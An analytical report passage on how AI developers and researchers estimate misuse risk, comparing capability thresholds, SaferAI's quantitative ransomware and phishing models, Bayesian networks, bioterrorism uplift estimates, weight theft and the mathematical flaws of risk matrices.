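Anthropic supplied some of the numbers for new weapons that were missing in February. According to thezvi, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance that each well-resourced threat actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is released, deliberately or by accident.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 1 in 200,000 per threat actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. His overall figures run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches about ten threat actors. The result depends on the number of actors as much as on any of the percentages, and thezvi asked what that number was.

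This range is the closest either report comes to defining "low", and its upper end is 400 times its lower end. The upper end, one chance in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% per year, which is not small by ordinary standards. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion in economic damage and lost health and life. A 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe that size has an expected cost of $32 billion per year, and Anthropic thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage.

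thezvi thought the chance of an attempt rather low and the chance of release far too low, especially for accidents. On attempts, Anthropic had itself cited credible evidence in February that secret weapons programmes exist. A programme need not be trying to build something worse than any known disease, so the evidence does not refute the figure, but it makes 1% hard to defend for a state that already has one. The numbers made this argument possible. With only "highly unlikely" to go on, he could have objected to the tone but not to a particular step.

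### Capability thresholds in place of likelihood

Developers also use a simpler kind of judgement that does not estimate likelihood. They describe a dangerous ability in advance, test whether a model has it, and commit to stronger controls if it does.

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

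In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had acted on the possibility before it reached a conclusion, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added controls. In the 2025 version, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift to threat actors with low to medium resources. Google DeepMind also uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect the weights of a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level.

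Thresholds are attractive because a developer can test a model before release but can't observe who will misuse it. A threshold also makes it harder to excuse a dangerous model by arguing that few people would want to misuse it. Developers can still move a threshold, however. thezvi noted that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He expected any leading developer to adjust its threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the danger was obvious. If he is right, the threshold partly reflects a judgement about risk that the developer has already made.

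Crossing a threshold does not determine how large the risk is, because the threshold describes the model without its controls. A model crosses CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use them. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's assessments, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It had given Opus 4.6 the same rating, and had called it highly uncertain whether that model crossed the threshold. The company's confidence in its controls must explain why the rating did not rise.

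A threshold also doesn't measure how many people would attempt misuse or how much harm each attempt would cause. Suppose two developers have equally capable models at OpenAI's High level. One offers its model to fifty vetted hospitals, and the other to anyone with a credit card. The second creates far more opportunity for misuse, but both models have the same level. The level also stays the same as a model improves past the threshold, and OpenAI has no level above Critical to show that a later model is more dangerous than Astra.

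For weight theft, a threshold gives better information about impact than about likelihood. Testing the model without its safeguards shows roughly what capabilities a thief would get, but not whether anyone will steal it. A Critical result might lead a developer to improve its security, but it might also make the model a more attractive target, and the level would be the same whichever effect was larger.

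## Numerical risk models as the alternative

A capability threshold can trigger stronger controls, but it doesn't show whether those controls are strong enough. Suppose misuse of a model would cause $1 billion of harm a year without controls, and the developer considers $50 million acceptable. A classifier that prevents 90% of the harm leaves $100 million, so the developer needs a better one. The developer couldn't calculate this if it knew only that its model was rated "High".

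Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) wrote *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They argue that developers don't measure harm, so they can't tell how much a control reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

Qualitative predictions are also hard to prove wrong. A developer that predicts a "significant" rise in cybercrime can claim to have been right about almost any outcome. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its risk model needs correcting. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) contrasts this vagueness with aviation. US regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A manufacturer whose aircraft is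 late and expensive can lobby to change that figure, but can't reinterpret it the way a developer under similar pressure can redefine "severe" to exclude what its model can do.

### How developers define acceptable risk

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such definitions in the safety frameworks of twelve developers and scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

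Vague terms such as "acceptable" matter more now that laws refer to developers' frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A court could more easily compare a developer's risk estimate with a promised limit of one in 10,000 per year than decide whether a risk was "acceptable".

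SaferAI advocates quantification, so it is not a neutral scorer. It took its criteria from a framework that its staff helped write. That framework defines risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. Several of the scorers also built SaferAI's numerical models. A developer that deliberately uses written arguments instead of numbers would lose marks for that choice. But the complaint that thresholds lacked measurable conditions applies to qualitative conditions too, so it doesn't depend on a preference for numbers.

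The scores have no unit, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it controls a third of its risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and they think low scores may be natural in such a young field. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, so no developer has a complete method that the others could adopt.

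### Building a model of ransomware

SaferAI published its own six-step method in December 2025, and Murray and colleagues applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals steal a company's data, lock its computers and demand money.

The team begins by choosing scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. It drops unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and favours attacks that have been common in the past. In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group in RAND's class OC3 attacks an organisation with 75 to 250 employees and a yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group seeks an average ransom of about $100,000.

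Next, the team breaks the risk into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. Attackers have to complete several steps, so the chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of each step, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked. If six steps each had a 60% chance, the whole attack would succeed about 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶). If AI raised each chance to 70%, it would succeed about 11.8% of the time, or about two and a half times as often.

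The team then uses police and industry data, past cases and a review by a cybersecurity expert to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help. To test one reviewer, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

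The remaining steps are to choose measures of AI capability, ask experts how each level would change the factors, and combine their answers in a simulation. The table shows the basic calculation. The experts discussed an initial pool of 200 groups, but the table's other figures are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
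| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 times |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $158 million | 3.2 times |

Together, the four changes more than triple the total damage, yet each is small enough that an assessor using five-level scales might leave every rating unchanged. Murray and colleagues also calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase, using logarithms because the factors multiply. Here the chance of success accounts for about 41% of the increase, attempts for 35%, the number of groups for 16% and damage per successful attack for 8%. A defender could use this breakdown to decide what to work on first.

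The full method uses ranges instead of single figures. For each factor, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible yearly losses. A developer could then say, for example, that it is 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion.

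### From a test score to a change in risk

The weakest step is linking AI capability to these factors. SaferAI uses two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and asks experts to imagine an AI model that reliably solves every task up to a given one and usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate, for example, how many attempts a criminal group would make with that model's help.

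Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system the team knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113, then credited the system with as many of the easiest tasks as it could without their ranks adding up to more than that. This gave the system the fourteen easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging a hypothetical model that might help criminals more or less than the real one.

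The human experts had seen only five of the tasks, so the team had to match the system's level to one of those five. The team ranks the chosen task 13th in its text but 16th in its table, and 16th would put the task above the level credited to the system. The slip is small, but an outsider can find it because the team published its working.

The hacking benchmarks also give little evidence about some factors that affect the damage. Experts disagreed strongly about whether a model that is good at hacking would also help criminals negotiate a ransom. Some doubted that better AI would create many new groups, because the main barrier to joining an established ransomware operation isn't technical. One operation, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

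### Human experts and simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five levels of capability on each benchmark, every expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, discuss them at a workshop and then revise them. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken a great deal of scarce expert time, so the team used a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

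The team also ran the LLM on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts. The LLM's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, so if the LLM's estimates of groups, attempts and damage were each 50% lower, its estimate of the total would be one-eighth as large. The human experts did estimate much larger increases in total risk than the LLM, in some cases more than ten times as large.

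It isn't clear whether the human experts or the simulated ones gave better estimates. The simulated experts agreed with each other more, but they were all the same LLM, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The LLM sometimes predicted that a more capable model would help criminals less, which makes little sense if that model can do everything the weaker one can. But one human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

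A few extreme answers may also have driven the human average. Murray and colleagues found that the average increase lay above the middle half of the simulated results. For example, if eight experts expect damage to double and one expects it to rise fiftyfold, the average is about a sevenfold rise, which none of them predicted.

### The warning against using the results

For seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 would increase the risk. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to get passwords or money. There was no consistent pattern by attacker skill, and none of the four factors drove the increase across all the scenarios.

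Murray and colleagues do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. This is more cautious than many published ratings, but even the comparisons may be unreliable, because the method can get the direction of a change wrong.

AI appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The team gives two reasons. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses.

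The formula for quantities, which calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, shows how this happens. Suppose the most likely baseline damage is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $21 million. The average is $5 million. If an LLM then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $3 million, with a range of $2 million to $4 million, the average is only $3 million. The model would show a 40% fall in damage even though the LLM estimated that AI would make attacks worse.

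### Updating the risk of phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, proposes that developers set quantitative limits on risk itself. Developers would estimate that risk with Bayesian networks, a more flexible kind of model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events or conditions, each with probabilities that depend on the ones before it. New evidence about one part changes the probabilities elsewhere.

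SaferAI also combines its estimates with these networks, but uses a simplified form mainly to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Jackson and colleagues emphasise combining different kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, and updating the result as more evidence arrives.

They illustrate the approach with phishing. They consider how AI affects the realism and number of messages, the choice of victims and the automation of attacks, as well as how it can help defenders. They aim to turn these observations into measurable variables.

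A small invented network shows how a test result changes a risk estimate. An assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can write highly persuasive personal messages. If it can, 10% of recipients will respond, and if it can't, 4% will. The expected response rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4%, or 5.8%. The model then passes a persuasion test that 80% of persuasive models and 20% of unpersuasive ones would pass. The chance that it is persuasive rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and the expected response rate rises to 7.8%. If the developer had set a limit of 7%, the test result would have raised the expected rate above it.

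On a verbal scale, the assessor would have to decide whether the test was enough to move a rating from Low to Moderate, whereas in a network the rules of probability determine the size of the change. But someone still has to supply the 80% and 20% figures, and the results won't reflect a danger that nobody included in the network.

Jackson and colleagues don't offer a single definitive threshold, and they describe how quickly the evidence can change. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to attack 17 organisations in a month but remained heavily involved. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. An assessor who based a network on the first case would have needed new probabilities within a year.

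### From a capability test to the risk of bioterrorism

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies similar reasoning to biological weapons. As Murray and colleagues describe this line of work, it starts with a hypothetical test result, such as AI increasing by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become.

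Uplift trials such as Anthropic's do not convert their results into a probability of harm. In an invented example of that conversion, a million people have relevant training, and AI raises the share who could make a given pathogen from 5% to 15%. Each capable person has a one in a million chance per year of trying, and 5% of attempts cause an epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic therefore rises from about 0.25% to 0.75%.

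If the true chance that someone tries were ten times lower, both results would be ten times lower, but AI would still triple the risk. The relative increase is therefore easier to defend than the absolute figure, provided that AI doesn't also make people more willing to try. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the absolute figure.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline. If the true chance of such an epidemic had been 10% per year, the chance of getting through thirty years without one would have been only about 4%. A baseline of 0.25% fits that record easily, but so would a much lower one.

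### Objections to numerical models

Critics can object that most of the inputs are still judgements, and that in eight of SaferAI's scenarios an LLM estimated the effect of AI. Defenders can reply that a written verdict depends on the same judgements but doesn't show how much each one matters. In the bioterrorism example, a critic who thinks that 1% of attempts would cause an epidemic can enter that figure, and the risk falls to a fifth of the original estimate. The team can also calculate which uncertain factor affects the result most and pay for research on it.

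This reply is convincing that numbers help organise a disagreement, but less so that they will improve with experience, because AI models, attackers and defences all change at once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI capability. They plan to register predictions about the results of cyber uplift studies in advance, which would be a fairer test.

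Numbers can also look more precise than they are. The ranges help, but they cover only the uncertainty within the model. SaferAI's cyber models leave out new defences and assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, and both choices raise the estimates. The models may also miss rare disasters, because the experts estimate averages and find extreme events hard to judge. The true figure could therefore lie above or below the range.

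Assessors can close some of these gaps. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimated damage by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's controls. In the ransomware table, AI adds $108 million of damage a year. If attackers had a 20% chance of unrestricted access, the expected increase would be about $22 million a year. Assessors can also report a broad band, such as $10 million to $100 million. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method that uses bands spanning orders of magnitude, which seems a sensible way to publish such uncertain estimates.

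A deeper objection is that experts might give better estimates if asked directly about the final outcome. An investigator who has seen hundreds of break-ins may have a good sense of how often criminals succeed without being able to list every way they do it. A detailed model counts only the routes its builders thought of. If it includes two independent routes with a 20% chance each, it gives a 36% chance that at least one works. If the builders missed a third independent route with the same chance, the true figure would be 49%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem but, for simplicity, made no allowance for unlisted routes.

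They also warn that experts may picture different attacks when estimating the factors. One may imagine a group that makes a few careful attempts, and another a group that makes hundreds of careless ones. Combining the first expert's success rate with the second's number of attempts would describe a group that doesn't exist. SaferAI's simulation reduces this risk by drawing all the factors in each run from one expert, although the same person might still imagine different groups for different questions.

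One reason to break the problem down is that a direct estimate doesn't show which step a control should target. Another is that a direct estimate is hard to update when a new model does better on one test. The team tries to stop dividing a step when further detail would add more error than it removes, particularly if there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. This rule is reasonable, but applying it takes judgement.

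Researchers could test the objection where good records exist. They could ask one group of experts to estimate next year's ransomware losses directly, ask another to estimate the separate factors, and see which result was closer to the actual losses. Until someone has done this, a developer would be wise to collect both kinds of estimate. If the model gives $150 million and the same experts estimate $1 billion when asked directly, the model may have missed something important.

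### Applying the method to weight theft

None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers the theft of model weights. In the closest one, a leading state spies on a large defence contractor to obtain design files and source code. The phishing and bioterrorism models also concern misuse.

A team could build a model of weight theft with the same four factors, and SaferAI already uses RAND's classes to describe attackers. The main difficulty would be the baseline. Murray and colleagues point out that for a type of attack that doesn't yet occur, the baseline number of attackers and attempts would be zero. Multiplying zero by an estimated increase still gives zero, so the modeller has to invent an absolute figure instead. Weight theft is close to this case, with only one or two known leaks. RAND's feasibility scores could guide the estimates of success, but someone would first have to turn a score such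 as 3 out of 5 into a probability.

Damage would also be hard to estimate, because most of the harm comes after the weights are stolen. SaferAI faced this problem in a scenario about criminals who steal passwords and sell them to other criminals. It modelled the theft in detail but had to make rougher assumptions about how often buyers use the passwords and what their attacks cost. It suggests linking separate models, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

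Suppose states make three attempts a year to steal model weights from leading developers, and each has a 10% chance of success. Suppose also that a stolen copy has a 5% chance of reaching criminals, who would then cause an extra $2 billion of damage. The expected damage through this route is 3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $30 million a year. If the chance of a copy reaching criminals were 50%, the expected damage would be $300 million a year. Neither figure includes the strategic loss from a rival state having the model.

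SaferAI's existing models could help with the last part of this calculation. They assume that attackers can use an AI system that has no effective controls, as they could with a stolen copy. The models may therefore fit the period after a theft better than they fit misuse of a well-guarded service.

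## Whether coarse ratings put risks in the right order

Few developers would have the resources to build a numerical model like SaferAI's for every threat on their list. A risk matrix takes much less work, and it would still be useful if it put the threats in the right order without measuring them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined whether matrices do this, defining the right order as the order of expected loss (likelihood multiplied by impact).

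### What a consistent matrix looks like

Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. A likelihood of 0.8 and an impact of 0.25 give a risk of 0.2, and so do a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.5. On a graph, all the points with a risk of 0.2 form a curve that slopes downwards, because a less likely event has to do more harm to carry the same risk. The edges of a matrix's cells run straight up or straight across, so they can't follow the curve. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, explains that some equal risks must therefore get different ratings.

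Cox therefore asked for less than a perfect ranking. His first condition is that every risk rated High should be larger than every risk rated Low. High and Low cells then can't share an edge, so the matrix needs at least one level between them. Suppose a High cell is directly to the right of a Low cell, with the border at an impact of 0.5, and both cover likelihoods from 0.5 to 1. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and an impact of 0.49 is rated Low, although its product is about 0.47. A risk with a likelihood of 0.55 and an impact of 0.51 is rated High, although its product is only about 0.28. A High cell also can't be in the bottom row or the leftmost column, because the cells there contain risks close to zero.

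The second condition is that a small rise in both likelihood and impact should not move a risk straight from Low to High. The third is that equal risks should get equal ratings. Cox required this only for the highest and lowest levels because no grid can achieve it everywhere. These conditions leave only one way to fill in a three-by-three matrix with three levels, and only one for a four-by-four. The table shows the smaller matrix, with the range of risk in each cell if the bands divide both scales into thirds.

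| Likelihood | Impact: bottom third | Impact: middle third | Impact: top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | Low (0 to 0.33) | Medium (0.22 to 0.67) | High (0.44 to 1) |
| Middle third | Low (0 to 0.22) | Medium (0.11 to 0.44) | Medium (0.22 to 0.67) |
| Bottom third | Low (0 to 0.11) | Low (0 to 0.22) | Low (0 to 0.33) |

High and Low never overlap here, but Medium runs from 0.11 to 0.67 and overlaps both.

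The bottom row of Cox's pattern rates the least likely events Low however much harm they would do, which is awkward for rating AI misuse. The rule follows from giving impact a maximum, but the top level of the Delphi study's severity rubric starts at a million deaths and has no upper limit. A 0.1% yearly chance of a billion deaths is a million expected deaths a year, which is hardly a Low risk. The bottom right cell therefore contains both negligible and enormous risks. No single rating fits them all, so an assessor has good reason to depart from Cox's pattern.

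Other departures are harder to defend. In a risk matrix, unacceptable risks are usually red and those that need monitoring yellow. A review of oil and gas papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most had assigned the colours inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

### How much a matrix can distinguish

Even a consistent risk matrix leaves most comparisons between hazards unsettled. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

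With the three-by-three matrix, an assessor can tell from the ratings alone which of two risks is larger only if one is High and the other Low. If the risks are spread evenly over the grid, one-ninth of them are High and five-ninths are Low, so a random pair contains one of each about 12% of the time. A Medium risk is usually larger than a Low one, but not always. If two risks have the same rating, an assessor with no other information can do no better than chance at picking the larger one.

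Cox calls the second part of this problem range compression, because a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Cox showed that a matrix can also order risks less accurately than a coin flip when their likelihood falls as their impact rises. In a two-by-two matrix that divides both scales at 0.5, a risk is Low if both values are below 0.5 and Medium if only one is above it. Suppose the likelihood and impact of every threat on the list add up to 0.75.

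| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

On this list, every Medium risk is at most 0.125 and every Low risk is at least 0.125. A manager who dealt with Medium risks first would get every comparison between the two levels wrong, except for ties, while choosing by coin toss would get about half of them right.

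Misuse and theft often follow a similar pattern. Fraud is common and does limited damage each time, whereas an attack with a biological weapon would be rare and could be catastrophic. But Cox's example assumes an exact relationship between frequency and severity, which real threats follow only loosely.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested for this problem using twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. The matrix still put the real infections in the right order wherever their ratings differed, but it gave the same low rating to risks that differed by a factor of about a thousand.

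The researchers found reversals only after adding four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although each had less than a tenth of the calculated risk of a real virus that it rated low. The real data contained no high risks, probably because blood services had already dealt with them, so the test was fairly easy. It also relied on the researchers' own severity scores, which ranged from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst.

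### The same faults on NIST's scales

NIST's five levels correspond to scores of 0 to 4, 5 to 20, 21 to 79, 80 to 95 and 96 to 100. Multiplying the scores for likelihood and impact shows how wide a range each risk rating covers.

| Risk rating in NIST's table | Smallest product | Largest product |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | 7,680 | 10,000 |
| High | 2,016 | 9,500 |
| Moderate | 441 | 7,900 |
| Low | 0 | 2,000 |
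| Very Low | 0 | 400 |

Coarse ratings compress differences between risks most in the middle of the scale. A threat that scores 22 for both likelihood and impact has a product of 484, and one that scores 79 for both has a product of 6,241. Both threats are rated Moderate, although the second product is about thirteen times the first.

The table also reverses the order of some risks. A threat with a likelihood of 21 and an impact of 96 is rated High, although its product of 2,016 is about a third of the product for the Moderate threat with two scores of 79. A Moderate risk can even have a higher product than a Very High one. A likelihood of 100 and an impact of 79 give 7,900, while a likelihood of 80 and an impact of 96 give 7,680.

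These calculations treat the scores as true quantities, which NIST does not claim they are. If an impact of 96 stood for a thousand times as much harm as an impact of 79, the threat rated High would be the larger one. NIST's table also gives more weight to impact than to likelihood. A Moderate likelihood with a Very High impact is rated a High risk, but a Very High likelihood with a Moderate impact is rated only Moderate. An organisation that fears a single disaster more than many small events with the same total expected loss could reasonably want this weighting.

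That defence works better for the reversals than for the compression, since nobody would choose to treat a risk that scores 22 on both scales like one that scores 79 on both. NIST says the difference between scores of 36 and 70 is relatively significant, even though both are Moderate on its scales. An assessor who keeps the scores next to the ratings can at least see such differences.

The table passes two tests. Every risk rated Very High has a larger product of likelihood and impact than every risk rated Very Low, which satisfies Cox's first condition. A threat that is at least as likely and at least as harmful as another also never gets a lower rating. However, when likelihood falls as impact rises, the second test applies to few pairs of threats.

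### Combining words for likelihood

A written assessment avoids multiplying scores, but readers still have to combine the likelihoods it describes in words. Anthropic, for example, calls several of the eight routes it assesses to a known weapon "unlikely" without giving percentages. Suppose an assessor calls seven routes "unlikely" and means 5% for each. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If "unlikely" means 20%, the top of NIST's band for the word when its scores are read as percentages, the chance is 79%. On the British intelligence yardstick, "unlikely" starts at about 25%, so the chance is at least 87%.

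Rating each step of an attack in words can make the whole attack seem more likely than it is. If an attack needs three independent steps and each has a 70% chance of working, the chance that all three work is 0.7³, or about 34%. An assessor could accurately rate every step "likely" even though the attack will probably fail.

Both results assume independence. The next table gives the two extremes as well.

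| Case | Independent | Succeed together as often as possible | Succeed together as rarely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of seven routes works, 5% each | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| All three steps work, 70% each | 34% | 70% | 10% |

Routes to misuse probably tend to succeed together, since one weakness in a classifier could open several of them. This brings the chance that at least one succeeds below 30%. Steps also tend to succeed together, because a group skilled enough for the first is more likely to manage the second, but this raises the chance that every step succeeds above 34%. If the assessor estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had worked, as SaferAI does, the estimates already include this effect and 34% is correct.

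Lookup tables can give a long chain of steps the same rating as a short one. One matrix in *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* combines two Moderate ratings into another Moderate, as NIST's table for overall likelihood does. If an assessor applied it repeatedly, a chain of ten Moderate steps would still be rated Moderate. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be about 0.1%. The review notes that some assessors avoid such matrices partly because each further combination loses information.

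Total risk has the same problem. According to an ISO standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. NIST lets organisations combine risks and generally treats the worst single impact as an upper limit on the total, but warns that the total can exceed this limit if several risks occur at once or the same one keeps recurring. A developer with forty Low misuse risks therefore can't conclude that its overall risk is Low.

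### The defence of matrices as sorting tools

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics but think critics expect the wrong thing of a matrix. The practitioner Talbot (2018) argues that matrices focus decision-makers on the highest priorities and promote discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to Cox and others, Talbot says that their findings are mainly valid within their scope, but that studying a poorly defined matrix without the inputs people use does not show how matrices perform in practice. This is a fair point about the two-by-two example, but it is less convincing as a response to compression, which Vatanpour and colleagues found in real data.

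An organisation can also make the ordering more reliable by having each band cover a tenfold range. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives as examples a likelihood band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year and a severity band from 1 to 10 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. With tenfold bands on both scales, each cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk, but moving up one level on either scale multiplies both ends of that range by ten. A risk rated two levels higher in total across the two scales is therefore never smaller, though risks in neighbouring cells can still be ranked in the wrong order. Tenfold bands suit threats that range from petty fraud to mass death much better than equal steps do, provided that the assessor can estimate a likelihood to within a factor of ten.

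However, readers don't always understand such bands. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The experiments used likelihood bands from the National Risk Register, most of which are five times higher than the one before. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions comparing flood risks. People who read a short text averaged 7.2, and the difference was not significant.

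In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 for some participants instead of 1 to 5. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4, so a developer that publishes a matrix should probably label it this way. But the participants were reading finished ratings of imaginary floods, so the experiments can't show whether security professionals would rank threats better with a matrix than without one. Talbot's claim about useful discussion is also untested.

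The third defence is that an ordinal rating claims less than a number. "Moderate" doesn't commit an assessor to a probability or an amount of harm that nobody could justify. This is a good reason not to invent a figure, but a manager who spends money in the order of the ratings still relies on that order being right. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the levels with ranges and probability distributions, which can express the same uncertainty without hiding differences in size. But an assessor then has to estimate the ranges, and there is little evidence to base them on for weight theft.

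A matrix is good enough for deciding which threats deserve closer study if the developer sets aside only those clearly low in both likelihood and impact. Any threat that could be catastrophic should stay on the list regardless of its likelihood rating, because misjudging one would do the most harm.

For threats with the same rating, NIST suggests considering how soon the harm would occur, the total harm if the event recurred, and whether one event would make others more likely. The last criterion would rank weight theft above an isolated fraud with the same rating, because a stolen copy makes many kinds of misuse easier.

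A matrix is a poor basis for dividing a budget, because its ratings don't show what a control would achieve. Suppose a High risk has an expected loss of $10 million a year and a Moderate one $4 million. For the same price, the developer can cut the first by 5% or the second by half. The first option would save $500,000 a year and the second $2 million, so the money should go to the risk with the lower rating.

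## Whether an adversary's intent can be rated

A developer that spends its budget where each dollar prevents the most harm assumes that reducing one risk leaves the others unchanged. That is reasonable for floods, but a thief who finds one route to the weights blocked may try another or steal from a competitor. How a threat actor responds depends on its intent, meaning how strongly it wants the outcome and what losses or exposure it would accept. An assessor can't inspect intent as they can a server. Goldstein and Sastry note that threat actors' skills and resources are also hard to establish, but those tend to leave traces.

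### Why the factors can't simply be multiplied

Many security assessments use the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Intent is part of the threat term. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations between the three.

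Suppose an attempt to steal a developer's weights would succeed 2% of the time in the first half of the year and 40% of the time in the second half, when the company is moving to new servers. The average over the year is 21%. If there is a 20% chance that someone makes an attempt this year, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.21, or 4.2%. This is correct if the thief picks a date at random, but a thief who knows about the move will wait for it, which raises the chance of a theft to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

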